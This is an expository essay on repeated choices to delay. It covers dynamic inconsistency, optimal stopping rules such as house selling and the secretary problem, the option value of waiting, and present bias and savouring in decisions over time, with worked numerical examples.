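# Repeated choices to delay: dynamic inconsistency, optimal stopping, and the choice between single acts and policies

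## When one choice to wait is made many times

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person or a firm, should choose given what it wants and believes. Much of it concerns single choices, but one branch, dynamic choice, deals with choices spread over time. The characteristic difficulty in dynamic choice is that a series of choices can serve an agent badly even though each one looked right when the agent made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, defines a dynamic choice problem this way and counts procrastination among the everyday examples.

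In the simplest example of this difficulty, an agent can press a button or wait at each of an endless series of steps, numbered from 1. Pressing at step t gives the agent t units and ends the game, and never pressing gives it nothing. At step 5, it can press for 5 units, or wait one step and press for 6. The same comparison favours waiting at every step, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, which is less than the one unit it could have had by pressing at step 1.

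The fault might lie in the agent's preferences, its options, its beliefs about what it will do later, or its habit of judging each act by itself. We need some terms to tell these apart.

### Utilities, trees and policies

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100, counts the effort of studying as a loss of 10, and would raise the chance of passing from 40 to 80 percent by studying. Studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40. Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will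 pass or fail. This reasoning is wrong because studying makes him more likely to pass.

A decision tree sets out choices in order. Each point of choice is a node, each available act is a branch, and each path ends in an outcome with a utility. A policy, or plan, picks a branch at every node the agent might reach. In act-level choice, the agent looks for the best act available now and treats its later choices as fixed or as something to predict. In policy-level choice, it compares policies by their overall results.

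For the button, a policy is a stopping rule, which determines whether the agent acts or waits at each step, given what it has seen so far. Optimal stopping is the mathematical theory of finding the stopping rule with the highest expected payoff. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a reward for stopping at each step and a separate reward for never stopping. For the button, these are t for pressing at step t and 0 for never pressing. If there is a deadline at step 100, an agent that compares each step only with the next does well, because it waits until step 100 and presses. Without the deadline, the same agent never presses. Ferguson excludes such cases by assuming, roughly, that rewards stay below a bound with a finite average. In the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, he extends one-step comparisons to problems without a deadline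 only under further conditions.

So far a unit has been worth the same whenever it arrives. Many models instead apply a discount factor, a number that multiplies a benefit or cost once for each period it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, 6 units one step away are worth 5.4 now, so the agent still prefers them to 5 units now. At step 9 the agent is indifferent between 9 units now and 10 a step later, and from step 10 onwards it prefers to press. Discounting at this rate therefore ends the delay in this case, but it would not if the button's payoff doubled at each step.

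Steady discounting also doesn't change which of two future rewards an agent prefers as they draw nearer, since both gain value by the same factor. An agent is dynamically consistent if it keeps ranking the same future options the same way unless it learns something new. Present bias, an extra weight on what happens now, breaks this consistency. Economists model it by multiplying the value of everything later by a factor beta, which is below 1. Suppose beta is 0.5, there is no other discounting, and an agent can have either 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 1 the agent values them at 5 and 7.5, so it prefers to wait for the larger reward. On day 10 it values the smaller reward at the full 10 and the larger still at 7.5, so it now prefers the smaller one even though it has learned nothing new.

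### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent may or may not foresee such a reversal, and may or may not give in to it. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives a small example that distinguishes these possibilities. At the start of a coffee break, a viewer prefers watching one episode of a television show to watching none, and prefers none to two, because two would leave work unfinished. After the first episode, the viewer prefers to watch another. After the second, the original ranking returns. The decision tree has two choice points (watch or not, then stop or continue) and three outcomes (no episodes, one or two).

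| End node | Value at the start | Value after one episode | Value after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| No episode | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One episode | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two episodes | 2 | 12 | 2 |

A naive agent makes the best plan at each moment and wrongly expects to keep to it. It starts the first episode intending to stop after it, finds that continuing is now worth 12 and stopping 10, and ends with an outcome that it values at 2 both before and after the break. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and picks the best act given them. It sees that if it starts, it will watch two episodes, so it compares 6 for watching nothing with 2 for watching both, and watches nothing. A resolute agent plans to watch one episode and does so, although continuing looks better at the time, and gets 10.

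The sophisticated agent ends up watching no episodes, even though at every moment it prefers one episode to none. It would give something up to bind itself, that is, to fix its later choices in advance. A timer that switched off the television after one episode would be worth up to 4 units to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, uses the classical example of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can sail past the sirens.

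Philosophers dispute whether resoluteness is really an alternative. Steele and Stefánsson find it hard to make sense of an agent that chooses against its own all-things-considered preference. If the agent cares about keeping its resolutions, they argue, that concern belongs in the utilities of the outcomes. Thoma argues instead that the plan to stop after one episode is best by the agent's initial ranking, but that ranking has changed after one episode, and if preferences are the standard of rational action, the standard has changed too. Calling the resolute agent the most successful of the three therefore assumes that its first and last rankings count for more than the middle one.

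An agent whose rankings never reverse can still lack a best path to follow. Steele and Stefánsson report an argument by the economist Peter Hammond that, among agents who choose by reasoning backwards from their later choices, only one with fully Bayesian preferences (an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities by the standard rule) can always plan to follow whichever path looks best at the start. But in the button case no path is best, even if the agent's preferences are constant and its arithmetic is flawless.

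### How choices at different times are linked

The sophisticated agent must judge how its present choice bears on its later ones, and decision theories treat that relation differently. Under causal decision theory, an agent values an act by what the act would cause, so whichever act it considers, it assigns the same probabilities to everything its acts cannot influence. Under evidential decision theory, an agent values an act by what it should expect on learning that it performs the act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises this as choosing the action with the best "news value".

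Weirich's entry illustrates the difference with two isolated players who think alike, know it, and must each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. One player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, but has no effect on the other's choice. The evidential theory therefore favours cooperating. The causal theory favours not cooperating, and Weirich agrees.

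One agent's choices at different times can depend on each other in several ways. The link may be causal, as when watching one episode produces the taste for another. It may be evidential, as when putting off a letter today gives someone evidence about whether they will put it off tomorrow, even if the first delay has no effect on the second. Or one procedure may produce both choices, just as two thermostats of the same make and setting switch on at the same temperature though neither acts on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) builds a theory on this last link, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best result. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, which compares the rival theories, explains that when such an agent considers a different output, it supposes that an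 identical copy's choice differs too.

The evidential link and the shared procedure are easy to confuse because two choices from one procedure are usually evidence for each other. But choices can share a procedure without the evidential link. An agent already certain of what it will do tomorrow gains no evidence about that choice from what it does today, but if one procedure produces both choices from the same inputs, they still cannot differ.

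### Why a fixed procedure repeats its answer

Suppose the agent at the button follows a fixed procedure that always gives the same act for the same situation, and that the situation is the same at every step. If the procedure gives "press", the game ends at step 1 and the agent gets 1 unit. If it gives "wait", the agent waits at every step and gets 0. The agent therefore cannot wait once and then press for 2 units, or get more than 1 unit in any other way.

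The agent can make the comparison that favoured waiting without knowing which step it has reached, because t + 1 exceeds t whatever t is. But it receives the larger sum only if it waits now and presses at the next step, and no procedure of this kind does that. When procedures are compared, pressing is better because it yields 1 and waiting yields 0.

In game theory, an information set is a group of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as absentminded if a single path can pass through the same information set more than once. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) requires a non-random strategy to assign one action to each information set, and the agent performs that action every time it arrives there. At a button with identical steps,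 all the nodes fall into one information set, so a non-random strategy selects the same action at every step.

The argument needs strong assumptions, the first of which is that the agent has no memory of earlier steps and no clock. An agent that can count can adopt the rule "press at step 100" and collect 100 units. An agent that can only record whether it has waited before can still wait once and then press, and a resolute agent needs at least this much memory to carry out the same plan. A note on the table or a display of the button's current payoff would also work, so Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids to memory. They also point out that the failure need not come from forgetting. A driver may picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the 17th.

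For the choice to wait to repeat, the agent must also receive no new information between steps, because a fixed procedure repeats its answer only when the situation is the same. Someone selling a house under a fixed rule of accepting the first offer above 300,000 can refuse several offers and then accept one without changing the rule, since each different offer is a different situation.

Finally, the agent must not randomise. If it presses with probability p at each step, it eventually presses with probability 1, and its expected payoff is 1/p, which is 2 units if it tosses a fair coin and 100 units if p is one in a hundred. No value of p is best, because lowering p raises the expected payoff until p reaches 0, where the payoff is nothing. A construction in Ferguson's textbook shows how close this assumption is to the previous one. Each observation comes with a new random number between 0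 and 1, and the agent stops whenever that number is below the required probability. The rule itself is then non-random, and the variation comes from what the agent observes. Randomising partly makes up for the forgetful agent's lack of a clock. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent without absentmindedness gains nothing from randomising, because some non-random policy does at least as well as any random one.

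Hordijk and Tijms (1972) name the same restrictions in their work on sequential cost problems. A memoryless rule depends on the present state and not on the history, a stationary rule does not depend on the time, and a non-randomised rule gives each act a probability of 0 or 1. If an agent faces a button that never changes and follows a rule that meets all three conditions, the agent will press it immediately or never.

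The argument so far shows which histories are possible, but not that an agent at one step ought to choose as if it were choosing for all of them. That further claim is disputed, and the dispute is best discussed alongside the puzzle of Satan's apple.

### Four sources of endless delay

Shifting preferences are the most familiar source of repeated delay. Andreou describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence first. Psychological experiments on humans and other animals suggest that such reversals are common when a small reward is near and a larger one is still distant. Each postponement then departs from the agent's own plan, and the agent will come to regret it.

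Delay can also arise because there is no best time to act. The agent at the button ranks step 2 above step 1, step 3 above step 2, and so on. Its preferences are consistent and never change, but for every step there is a later one it prefers. A wine that improves forever presents the same difficulty in choosing when to drink it.

Even a short list of options can have no best option if the preferences among them form a cycle. Andreou imagines someone choosing among three jobs: A is very stimulating and badly paid, B is middling in both respects, and C is dull and very well paid. This person prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the difference in pay seems too small to justify giving up the more interesting work. But the difference in pay between A and C is large, and he prefers C to A, so for each job there is another he prefers. Similarly, an agent choosing when to stop may prefer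 each date to the one before it, yet prefer the first date to the last.

The remaining source is the agent's beliefs about its later choices. In the button case, waiting at step 5 is worth 6 units only if the agent will press at step 6. An agent certain that it would press at step 6 should therefore wait, while one certain that it would wait at every later step should value waiting at 0 and press immediately for 5 units. An agent can keep waiting forever, judging it best at each step, only if it keeps wrongly expecting to press later.

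## Waiting for a better offer: when repeated delay is rational

An agent can also judge waiting best many times in a row and be right each time. The usual example is selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time. The seller can accept an offer, which ends the sale, or refuse it for good and pay for another. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, solves a version in which each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of earlier offers. Suppose each offer, including the first, costs the seller 0.02. The seller knows all this and wants to maximize the expected net payoff, which is the price minus the total cost of the offers.

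### The threshold

Let V be the expected net payoff of the best rule before any offer has come in. A seller who refuses an offer is back in the same position, because the refused offer is gone, the money already spent is lost either way, and new offers come from the same range at the same cost. Refusing is therefore always worth V from that point on, so the seller should accept any offer of at least V and refuse anything lower.

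To find V, let X be the next offer. The seller pays 0.02 to see it and then has the larger of X and V:

V = E[max(X, V)] − 0.02

Here E stands for expected value. Subtracting V from both sides and moving the cost across gives:

E[max(X − V, 0)] = 0.02

The left side is the expected gain of one more offer over V, with offers below V counting as no gain, and the right side is the cost of that offer. An offer exceeds V with probability 1 − V, and when it does, the excess averages (1 − V)/2. So (1 − V)²/2 = 0.02, which gives 1 − V = 0.2 and V = 0.8. For any cost c up to 0.5, the same steps give a threshold of 1 − √(2c).

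One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the seller waits for five offers on average. Accepted offers average 0.9 and five offers cost 0.1, so the expected net payoff is 0.8, the same as the threshold. Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, prove that the two are equal for other distributions of offers too.

Comparing whole policies leads to the same number:

| Lowest offer accepted | Average price | Average number of offers | Average total cost | Average net payoff |
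|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

Choosing one act at a time therefore leads to the same result here as choosing a whole policy. A seller who decides on each offer by comparing it with what they can expect from refusing it, and who correctly predicts their own later choices, follows the policy with the highest payoff.

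The seller never has reason to abandon the rule, even after a bad run. About 1 percent of the time, the first twenty offers all fall below 0.8 and the seller has spent 0.40 without selling. If one of the early offers was 0.79, the seller would have done better to take it, and may well regret the outcome. But the seller cannot recover the 0.40, the expected payoff from here on is still 0.8, and no other rule has a higher expected payoff.

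The seller would gain nothing if refused offers stayed open. An offer of 0.79 that was not worth accepting when it arrived is not worth accepting later, because the seller's prospects have not changed. Ferguson's chapter shows that the same threshold is best whether or not the seller can return to earlier offers.

### What happens when waiting is free

As the cost of each offer falls, the seller's threshold rises. At a cost of 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the seller waits for ten offers on average. At 0.00005, it is 0.99 and the average wait is a hundred offers. If offers cost nothing, the threshold is 1. An offer has zero probability of reaching it, so the seller never sells.

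The seller could do far better than that by accepting the first offer of at least 0.99, which brings in 0.995 on average. But a seller who expects 0.995 from refusing should refuse an offer of 0.992, so the threshold should rise to 0.995. With that threshold, the seller expects 0.9975 from refusing and should raise it again. Every threshold below 1 has an average payoff higher than the threshold itself, so the seller's rule would always accept some offers that the seller would do better to refuse. At a cost of 0.02, a threshold of 0.8 has an average payoff of exactly 0.8, so this problem does not arise.

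Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn state the general result for free offers without a deadline in *An Unexpected Connection Between Branching Processes and Optimal Stopping*. The seller can get as close as they like to the highest possible offer, but can attain it only if that offer has a positive probability. If the offers were whole numbers of cents from 1 to 100, all equally likely, the best rule would be to wait for 100. This would take a hundred offers on average, and the seller would sell with probability 1.

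Impatience can have the same effect as a cost. If offers are free but the seller applies a discount factor of 0.9 to each further period, the threshold is about 0.63.

### Working backwards from a deadline

A deadline also removes the difficulty. As Assaf and colleagues note, backward induction always finds a best rule when the number of offers is fixed in advance. The method starts at the last step, where only one choice remains, and uses the value of each step to settle the step before.

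Suppose the offers are free again and the seller must take the last one if they reach it. The last offer averages 0.5, so a seller with one more offer to come should accept anything from 0.5 upwards. When two offers are left, the first is above 0.5 half the time, and it then averages 0.75. The other half of the time, the seller refuses it and gets an average of 0.5 from the last. Having two offers left is therefore worth 0.625 on average, so a seller with two more to come should accept anything from 0.625 upwards.

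*The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) gives the general formula. If μₙ is the threshold for an offer that arrives with n more to come, then μ₀ = 0 and μₙ = E[max(X, μₙ₋₁)]. With offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.695 with three more to come, 0.775 with five and 0.861 with ten. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches and is zero for the last offer, so the seller always sells.

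If each offer costs 0.02, the same calculation gives thresholds of 0.48 with one more offer to come, 0.595 with two and 0.778 with ten, and the threshold approaches 0.8 as the deadline moves further away. The problem without a deadline is then almost the same as one with a distant deadline. When offers are free, the two problems differ. As the deadline moves further away, the best expected payoff approaches 1 and the best rule approaches refusing every offer, but a seller without a deadline who refuses every offer gets 0.

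### The one-step look-ahead rule

Backward induction can require a lot of computation, so it is useful to know when an agent can do as well by looking only one step ahead. Under the one-step look-ahead rule, the agent compares the reward for stopping now with the expected reward for continuing for exactly one more step and then stopping. It stops the first time that stopping now is at least as good.

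If a best rule exists and the comparison favours going on, then going on is right, because at least one way of going on beats stopping. The comparison is less reliable when it favours stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of a reward that is 1 at the start, 0 at the next step, 2 at the one after and 0 from then on. An agent following the look-ahead rule takes the 1, because the next reward is 0, and so misses the 2.

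The house seller who cannot go back to refused offers makes the same mistake under this rule. Waiting for the next offer and accepting it regardless of its size is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the seller accepts any offer of at least 0.48 and gets about 0.70 on average. This comparison leaves out the seller's option to refuse the next offer as well.

If refused offers stay open, the look-ahead rule is optimal. One more offer raises a best offer of m by (1 − m)²/2 on average and costs 0.02, so the rule calls for stopping once m reaches 0.8. The best offer so far can never fall, so if another offer is not worth its cost now, it won't be later. Chow and Robbins call this the monotone case. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) expresses the same condition by requiring that, whenever the look-ahead rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping in every situation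 that could follow if the agent waited.

When there is a deadline, backward induction shows why this condition is enough. Suppose the comparison favours stopping now over stopping one step later, and will do so at every later step, whatever happens. At the second-to-last step, the only alternative to stopping is to stop at the last step, which is no better. At the step before that, an agent that goes on can therefore do no better than stop at the next step, which is no better than stopping immediately. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the present.

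Chow and Robbins then extend the result to a seller who cannot go back to earlier offers. This seller can never do better than one who can go back. But if both accept the first offer of at least 0.8, they get the same amount, because that offer is also the best so far. The threshold must therefore be best for both of them.

Without a deadline, the look-ahead rule can fail even in the monotone case. The button problem trivially meets the monotone condition because the rule's comparison never favours stopping, so an agent who follows the rule never presses the button.

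Because the rule looks only one step ahead, it can also make the agent stop too early. In an example from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, with numbers added, an agent owes 0.9 and can settle the debt or toss a fair coin. When the coin first lands heads, the agent can settle for nothing. After one tails the debt is 1.9, and after two in a row it is 3.9, roughly doubling each time. Tossing once and then settling costs 0.95 on average, so an agent following the rule pays 0.9 now, and it would also settle at any later step. Yet an agent that keeps tossing until the first heads pays nothing, with probability 1.

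The chapter rules out such cases by adding a condition that limits how much of the expected benefit of waiting can come from ever larger, ever less likely gains. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) proves that the look-ahead rule is optimal in monotone problems, with or without a deadline, if rewards are never negative and their maximum is not too large on average. The proof also assumes that the payoff from never stopping equals the upper limit of the payoffs from stopping late, which is false in the button case.

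### When a best rule exists

Two conditions together guarantee that a stopping problem has a best rule. Derbazi (2024), in *On a connection between total positivity and Bernoulli stopping problems*, gives them in their standard form. Write Yₙ for the payoff from stopping at step n and Y∞ for the payoff from never stopping. Then the conditions are:

1. E[sup Yₙ] is finite, where sup Yₙ is the highest payoff that stopping at any step would bring.
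2. lim sup Yₙ ≤ Y∞ with probability 1, where lim sup Yₙ is the highest level to which the payoffs keep returning, however late the step.

The first condition is that an agent with perfect foresight, which could see all the payoffs and pick the highest, would have a finite expected payoff. This means no ordinary agent can raise its expected payoff without limit by waiting for ever larger and rarer prizes. The second condition is that an agent that puts off stopping for longer and longer loses nothing by never stopping. When both conditions hold, the agent does best by stopping as soon as the payoff for stopping is at least the highest expected payoff it could get by continuing.

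The seller who pays 0.02 per offer meets both conditions. Even with perfect foresight, the seller can never net more than 0.98. Because the costs grow without limit, the payoff from selling falls toward minus infinity as the sale is delayed, and the payoff from never selling is also minus infinity. When offers are free, the first condition still holds because no offer exceeds 1. The second fails because offers close to 1 keep arriving forever, while never selling pays 0. It fails in the same way for a wine that improves forever but is worth nothing if it is never drunk.

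The first condition becomes a real restriction on the seller's problem if offers have no upper limit. *Applications. Markov Models* shows that it holds if the square of the offer has a finite average, which is not the case when very large offers are too common. The chapter also reports Robbins's proof that the threshold rule remains best without this condition, provided that rules with infinite expected losses are excluded. Ferguson keeps the condition because some of the excluded rules also have infinite expected gains, and it is unclear how to rank them.

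### Waiting for information

The seller waits because a better offer may come. An agent may also wait to learn more about an option it already has. Hill's *Knowing When to Stop* (2009) gives the example of a governor who must decide when to stop watching an approaching hurricane and order an evacuation. The best-known treatment in economics, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), uses investments that can turn out well or badly to explain the value of waiting.

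For example, a firm can build a plant for 100, either now or next year. The plant will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which in a year. It cannot get its money back once it has built, and its discount factor is 0.9 per year.

If the firm builds now, its expected profit is 120 − 100 = 20. If it waits, it builds only after good news, earning 80, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected profit is then 40, which is worth 36 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable. The difference of 16 is the option value of waiting. It equals the 18 gained, after discounting, by avoiding an even chance of losing 40, minus the 2 lost by delaying an expected profit of 20 for a year.

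The option value can be large enough that the firm should delay investments that look very good. If the plant cost 80, building now would bring an expected profit of 40, but waiting would be worth 45. Although the plant is worth 120 on average, the firm should build now only if it costs less than about 71.

Waiting has this value only because the news can change what the firm does. If the two possible values were 130 and 110, the firm would build in either case, and waiting would reduce its expected profit from 20 to 18. The value of waiting also depends on the firm being unable to undo the investment. If it could resell the plant for 100 after a year, it would lose only 10 in the bad case, and its expected profit from building now would be 35, almost as much as from waiting.

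Looking only one step ahead would mislead the firm. It would value building now at 20 and building next year, whatever the news, at 18, so it would build now. But the problem isn't monotone. After bad news, the same comparison favours waiting longer, because a loss of 40 matters less the later it comes. Ano finds a similar difficulty for an agent that must learn an unknown probability of success from a series of trials. What the agent learns can switch the comparison from favouring stopping to favouring going on, so finding the best rule generally requires backward induction.

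### Passing over good candidates

In the secretary problem, the best rule involves turning down good options because they come early. An employer interviews ten candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The employer can rank the candidates seen so far but knows nothing about the rest, and succeeds only by hiring the best of the ten.

The lecture notes *Optimal stopping* give the two probabilities needed. Candidate number t is the best so far with probability 1/t, and such a candidate is the best of all ten with probability t/10. If the third candidate is the best so far, hiring them succeeds with probability 0.3. If the employer instead waits for the next candidate who is better than all before, the probability of success is:

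(3/10) × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9) ≈ 0.399

So the employer should reject the third candidate. For the fourth, the figures are 0.4 for hiring and 0.398 for waiting, so hiring is slightly better. The sum in brackets loses a term with each candidate, so hiring a candidate who is the best so far stays better from then on. This is the monotone case again, with each step running from one best-so-far candidate to the next. Derbazi treats the secretary problem as one of a larger family of problems in which the agent can stop only on a success and compares stopping on the current success with stopping on the next.

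The employer should thus reject the first three candidates, however good they are, and then hire the first one who is better than all before. This finds the best candidate about 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for hiring the first. With many candidates, the best rule is to reject roughly the first 37 percent before applying the same test, and it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. With ten candidates, there is a 30 percent chance that the best is among the first three, whom the employer rejects. Those rejections are still justified because they give the employer a standard for judging later candidates.

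### Why this kind of delay is coherent

The house seller's plan does not change as time passes. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, explain that stopping problems are dynamically consistent when the agent maximises an ordinary expected payoff. At any later step, the best plan is the rest of the original one. Naive agents, sophisticated agents and agents that bind themselves at the start therefore all behave alike. Under present bias, these agents can behave differently, as Hu and Zhou (2024) show in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*.

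The seller's rule also makes waiting depend on the offer the seller sees. Even a seller with no memory or clock could follow it, and would still wait for a while and then sell, because the offers vary, unlike the button, which stays the same.

The seller also eventually sells with probability 1, because the chance of still waiting after n offers is 0.8ⁿ, which falls towards zero. It is about 11 percent after ten offers and 1 percent after twenty. When the seller refuses an offer of 0.7 because waiting is worth 0.8, they will get 0.8 on average by applying the same rule to later offers. An agent at the button, by contrast, waits for a payoff that it will pass up when it makes the same comparison again.

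A seller with free offers and a threshold of 0.99 sells with probability 1 but could always do better with a higher threshold, so being sure to sell is not enough to make a rule the best one. A good rule can also lead to never acting. The firm that receives bad news is right never to build, because building would lose 40 and doing nothing loses nothing. *Applications. Markov Models* describes a similar case in which an investor holds the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and the share price tends to drift downwards. The investor should use this right only if the price rises high enough, which may never happen. Never using it is then part of the best rule, because once the price has fallen for good, every later opportunity to act pays zero, the same as not acting.

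## A pleasure that always looks best three days from now

The house seller ranks plans the same way every day, so a plan to wait for a good offer ends in a sale. An agent that ranks dates by how far off they are may find that its favourite date moves back a day with each day that passes. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, found a preference that could have this effect. He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for a kiss from a film star of their choice, if it were certain to happen either immediately or after one of five delays. The table gives their average answers to this hypothetical question, relative to the average for an immediate kiss.

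| Delay | None | 3 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative price | 1 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 1.31 | 0.64 |

The same students placed less value on gaining $4, or on avoiding a loss of $4 or $1,000, when the gain or loss was further in the future. But they would pay about 1.8 times as much to avoid an electric shock in ten years as to avoid an immediate one.

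The peak's exact position is uncertain. The standard errors are 0.49 for the three-day figure and 0.28 for the one-day figure, so the sample is too small to show that three days is better than one. It is easier to believe that people put off treats at all. When Loewenstein offered 37 undergraduates a hypothetical dinner at a fancy French restaurant, 84 percent chose next weekend over this weekend.

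### The pleasure of looking forward

Loewenstein's explanation is that people enjoy looking forward to a pleasure, which he calls savouring, and dread things they expect to dislike. *Making Choices over Time* (Bushong, 2025) models this with φ, the pleasure of spending a day expecting the kiss tomorrow, and δ, the daily discount factor. If a kiss today is worth 1, a kiss tomorrow is worth φ + δ and a kiss the day after is worth δ(φ + δ). Tomorrow is best if φ + δ is greater than 1 and δ is less than 1. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the three values are 1, 1.45 and 1.38.

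In Loewenstein's own model, savouring begins as soon as the person has a date in mind and grows as the date approaches, so the best delay can be longer than a day. The model predicts that people will put off pleasures that are brief and easy to imagine. A kiss from a film star is both, and other reasons for waiting hardly apply to it, since three days of preparation would add little and the kiss would be just as scarce after the wait.

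Suppose a person has this preference afresh each day. On Monday, the best day for the kiss is Thursday. On Thursday it is Sunday, and on Sunday it is Wednesday, so the person always plans to take the kiss and never does. Loewenstein saw this consequence and called it "reverse time inconsistency", because the more familiar kind makes people take a pleasure sooner than they had planned. His examples are children who hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale, and adults who say they desperately need a holiday but keep saving their days off.

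He also thought such delay would usually end, because people book things, make promises to others, and may lose faith in their own plans. Someone who has already put the kiss off once may no longer believe it will happen on the new date, and would then have nothing to savour and no reason to wait.

While the belief lasts, though, endless delay does less harm here than at the button. In Bushong's model, a person who expects every day that the kiss will come tomorrow enjoys 0.5 a day. With a discount factor of 0.95, this adds up to 10, while a kiss that actually happens brings at most 1.45. A person who correctly predicts their own conduct can't have this pleasure. Bushong imagines someone for whom a holiday is worth its $10,000 price only if they can look forward to it for months. They would book and go if the booking were final, but if they can cancel at the last minute and lose only $50,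 they never book, because they foresee that they will cancel.

### Which weights keep plans consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which preferences avoid such changes of plan. He assumed that an agent multiplies each future benefit by a weight λ that depends only on how far off the benefit is, with λ(0) = 1. The result is easiest to derive if we count time in whole days.

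On day 0, the agent trades off benefits on days n and n + 1 at the ratio λ(n + 1)/λ(n). A day later, the same two dates are n − 1 and n days off, and the ratio is λ(n)/λ(n − 1). If these ratios differ, there are two rewards whose relative size falls between them, and the agent will reverse its ranking of those rewards overnight. To rule out every such reversal, all the ratios must be equal:

λ(n + 1)/λ(n) = λ(n)/λ(n − 1) = … = λ(1)/λ(0) = k

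It follows that λ(n) = kⁿ, which is discounting at a constant rate.

Strotz proved this in continuous time for someone who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period. Under the best plan on day 0, λ(t)u′(t) is the same at every date, where u′(t) is the unweighted utility of the last unit consumed at t. So u′ must change at the same proportional rate as λ, in the opposite direction. When the agent plans again at a later time τ, the weight becomes λ(t − τ). The old and new plans agree for every t and τ only if λ changes at a constant proportional rate, so again λ(t) = kᵗ.

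Consistency does not rule out endless delay, however. The theorem allows k to be greater than 1, and an agent with k = 1.1 never changes its ranking but always prefers a later date for an unchanging pleasure. Like the agent at the button, it has no best date. Inconsistency also doesn't always cause delay. If the weights always fall with delay, even unevenly, an agent never puts off a single unchanging pleasure, because "now" is best every day. The kiss has a best date, but it is always three days away because the weights first rise and then fall. Strotz mentions rising weights only in a footnote, where he says they would produce a miser who saves for a planned purchase and continually postpones it.

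The theorem also assumes that the weights depend on distance from the present. Strotz contrasts this with a person who looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. The birthday adds the same value to that date whether it is a month away or has arrived, so the person waits until then and drinks the champagne.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

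The birthday and the kiss both give someone a reason to wait, but only the kiss leads to a change of plan. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that explain the difference. Consider the smallest payment for which a person would wait one extra week instead of taking $100. Call this payment a if the person chooses today and the $100 is available today, b if the person chooses today and the $100 is due in four weeks, and c if the person chooses in four weeks, when the $100 is available immediately.

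| Property | What stays the same | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The ranking on a given day, if both payments move later by the same amount | a = b |
| Time invariance | The ranking of payments at given delays, whatever day the person chooses | a = c |
| Time consistency | The ranking of payments on given calendar dates, whatever day the person chooses | b = c |

Any two of these equalities imply the third, and Halevy proves that the same is true of the properties in general. In Strotz's theorem, weights that depend only on distance make the agent's preferences time invariant, so its plans are consistent only if its preferences are also stationary.

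The answers of Loewenstein's students violate stationarity, since a three-day wait appealed to them if it started now but would not if it started in a year. Endless postponement also requires time invariance, which the survey did not test because the students answered on a single day. The champagne drinker's preferences are neither stationary nor time invariant, but they are time consistent. *Time consistency and stationarity* uses a similar example about wine and argues that stationarity, unlike time consistency, has no intuitive appeal.

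Halevy ran an experiment in which first-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between real sums of money. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, but 15 of those 56 did not have stationary preferences. Such a student may doubt that the experimenter will pay in the future, and so want the money now, but be willing to wait from week four to week five, both in advance and when week four arrives. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences, so questions asked on a single day would not have revealed their inconsistency. When the date arrived, 37 of the 61 had become less patient and 24 had become more patient. The savourer's kind of change is therefore not rare, although these students were choosing between sums of money and may have had quite different reasons.

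Confusing stationarity, time invariance and time consistency can also lead to wrong conclusions about groups. Earlier work had suggested that a group's preferences are almost always time inconsistent unless one member dictates them. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that group preferences no single member dictates cannot be stationary, but can be time consistent if they are not time invariant.

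### An example with numbers

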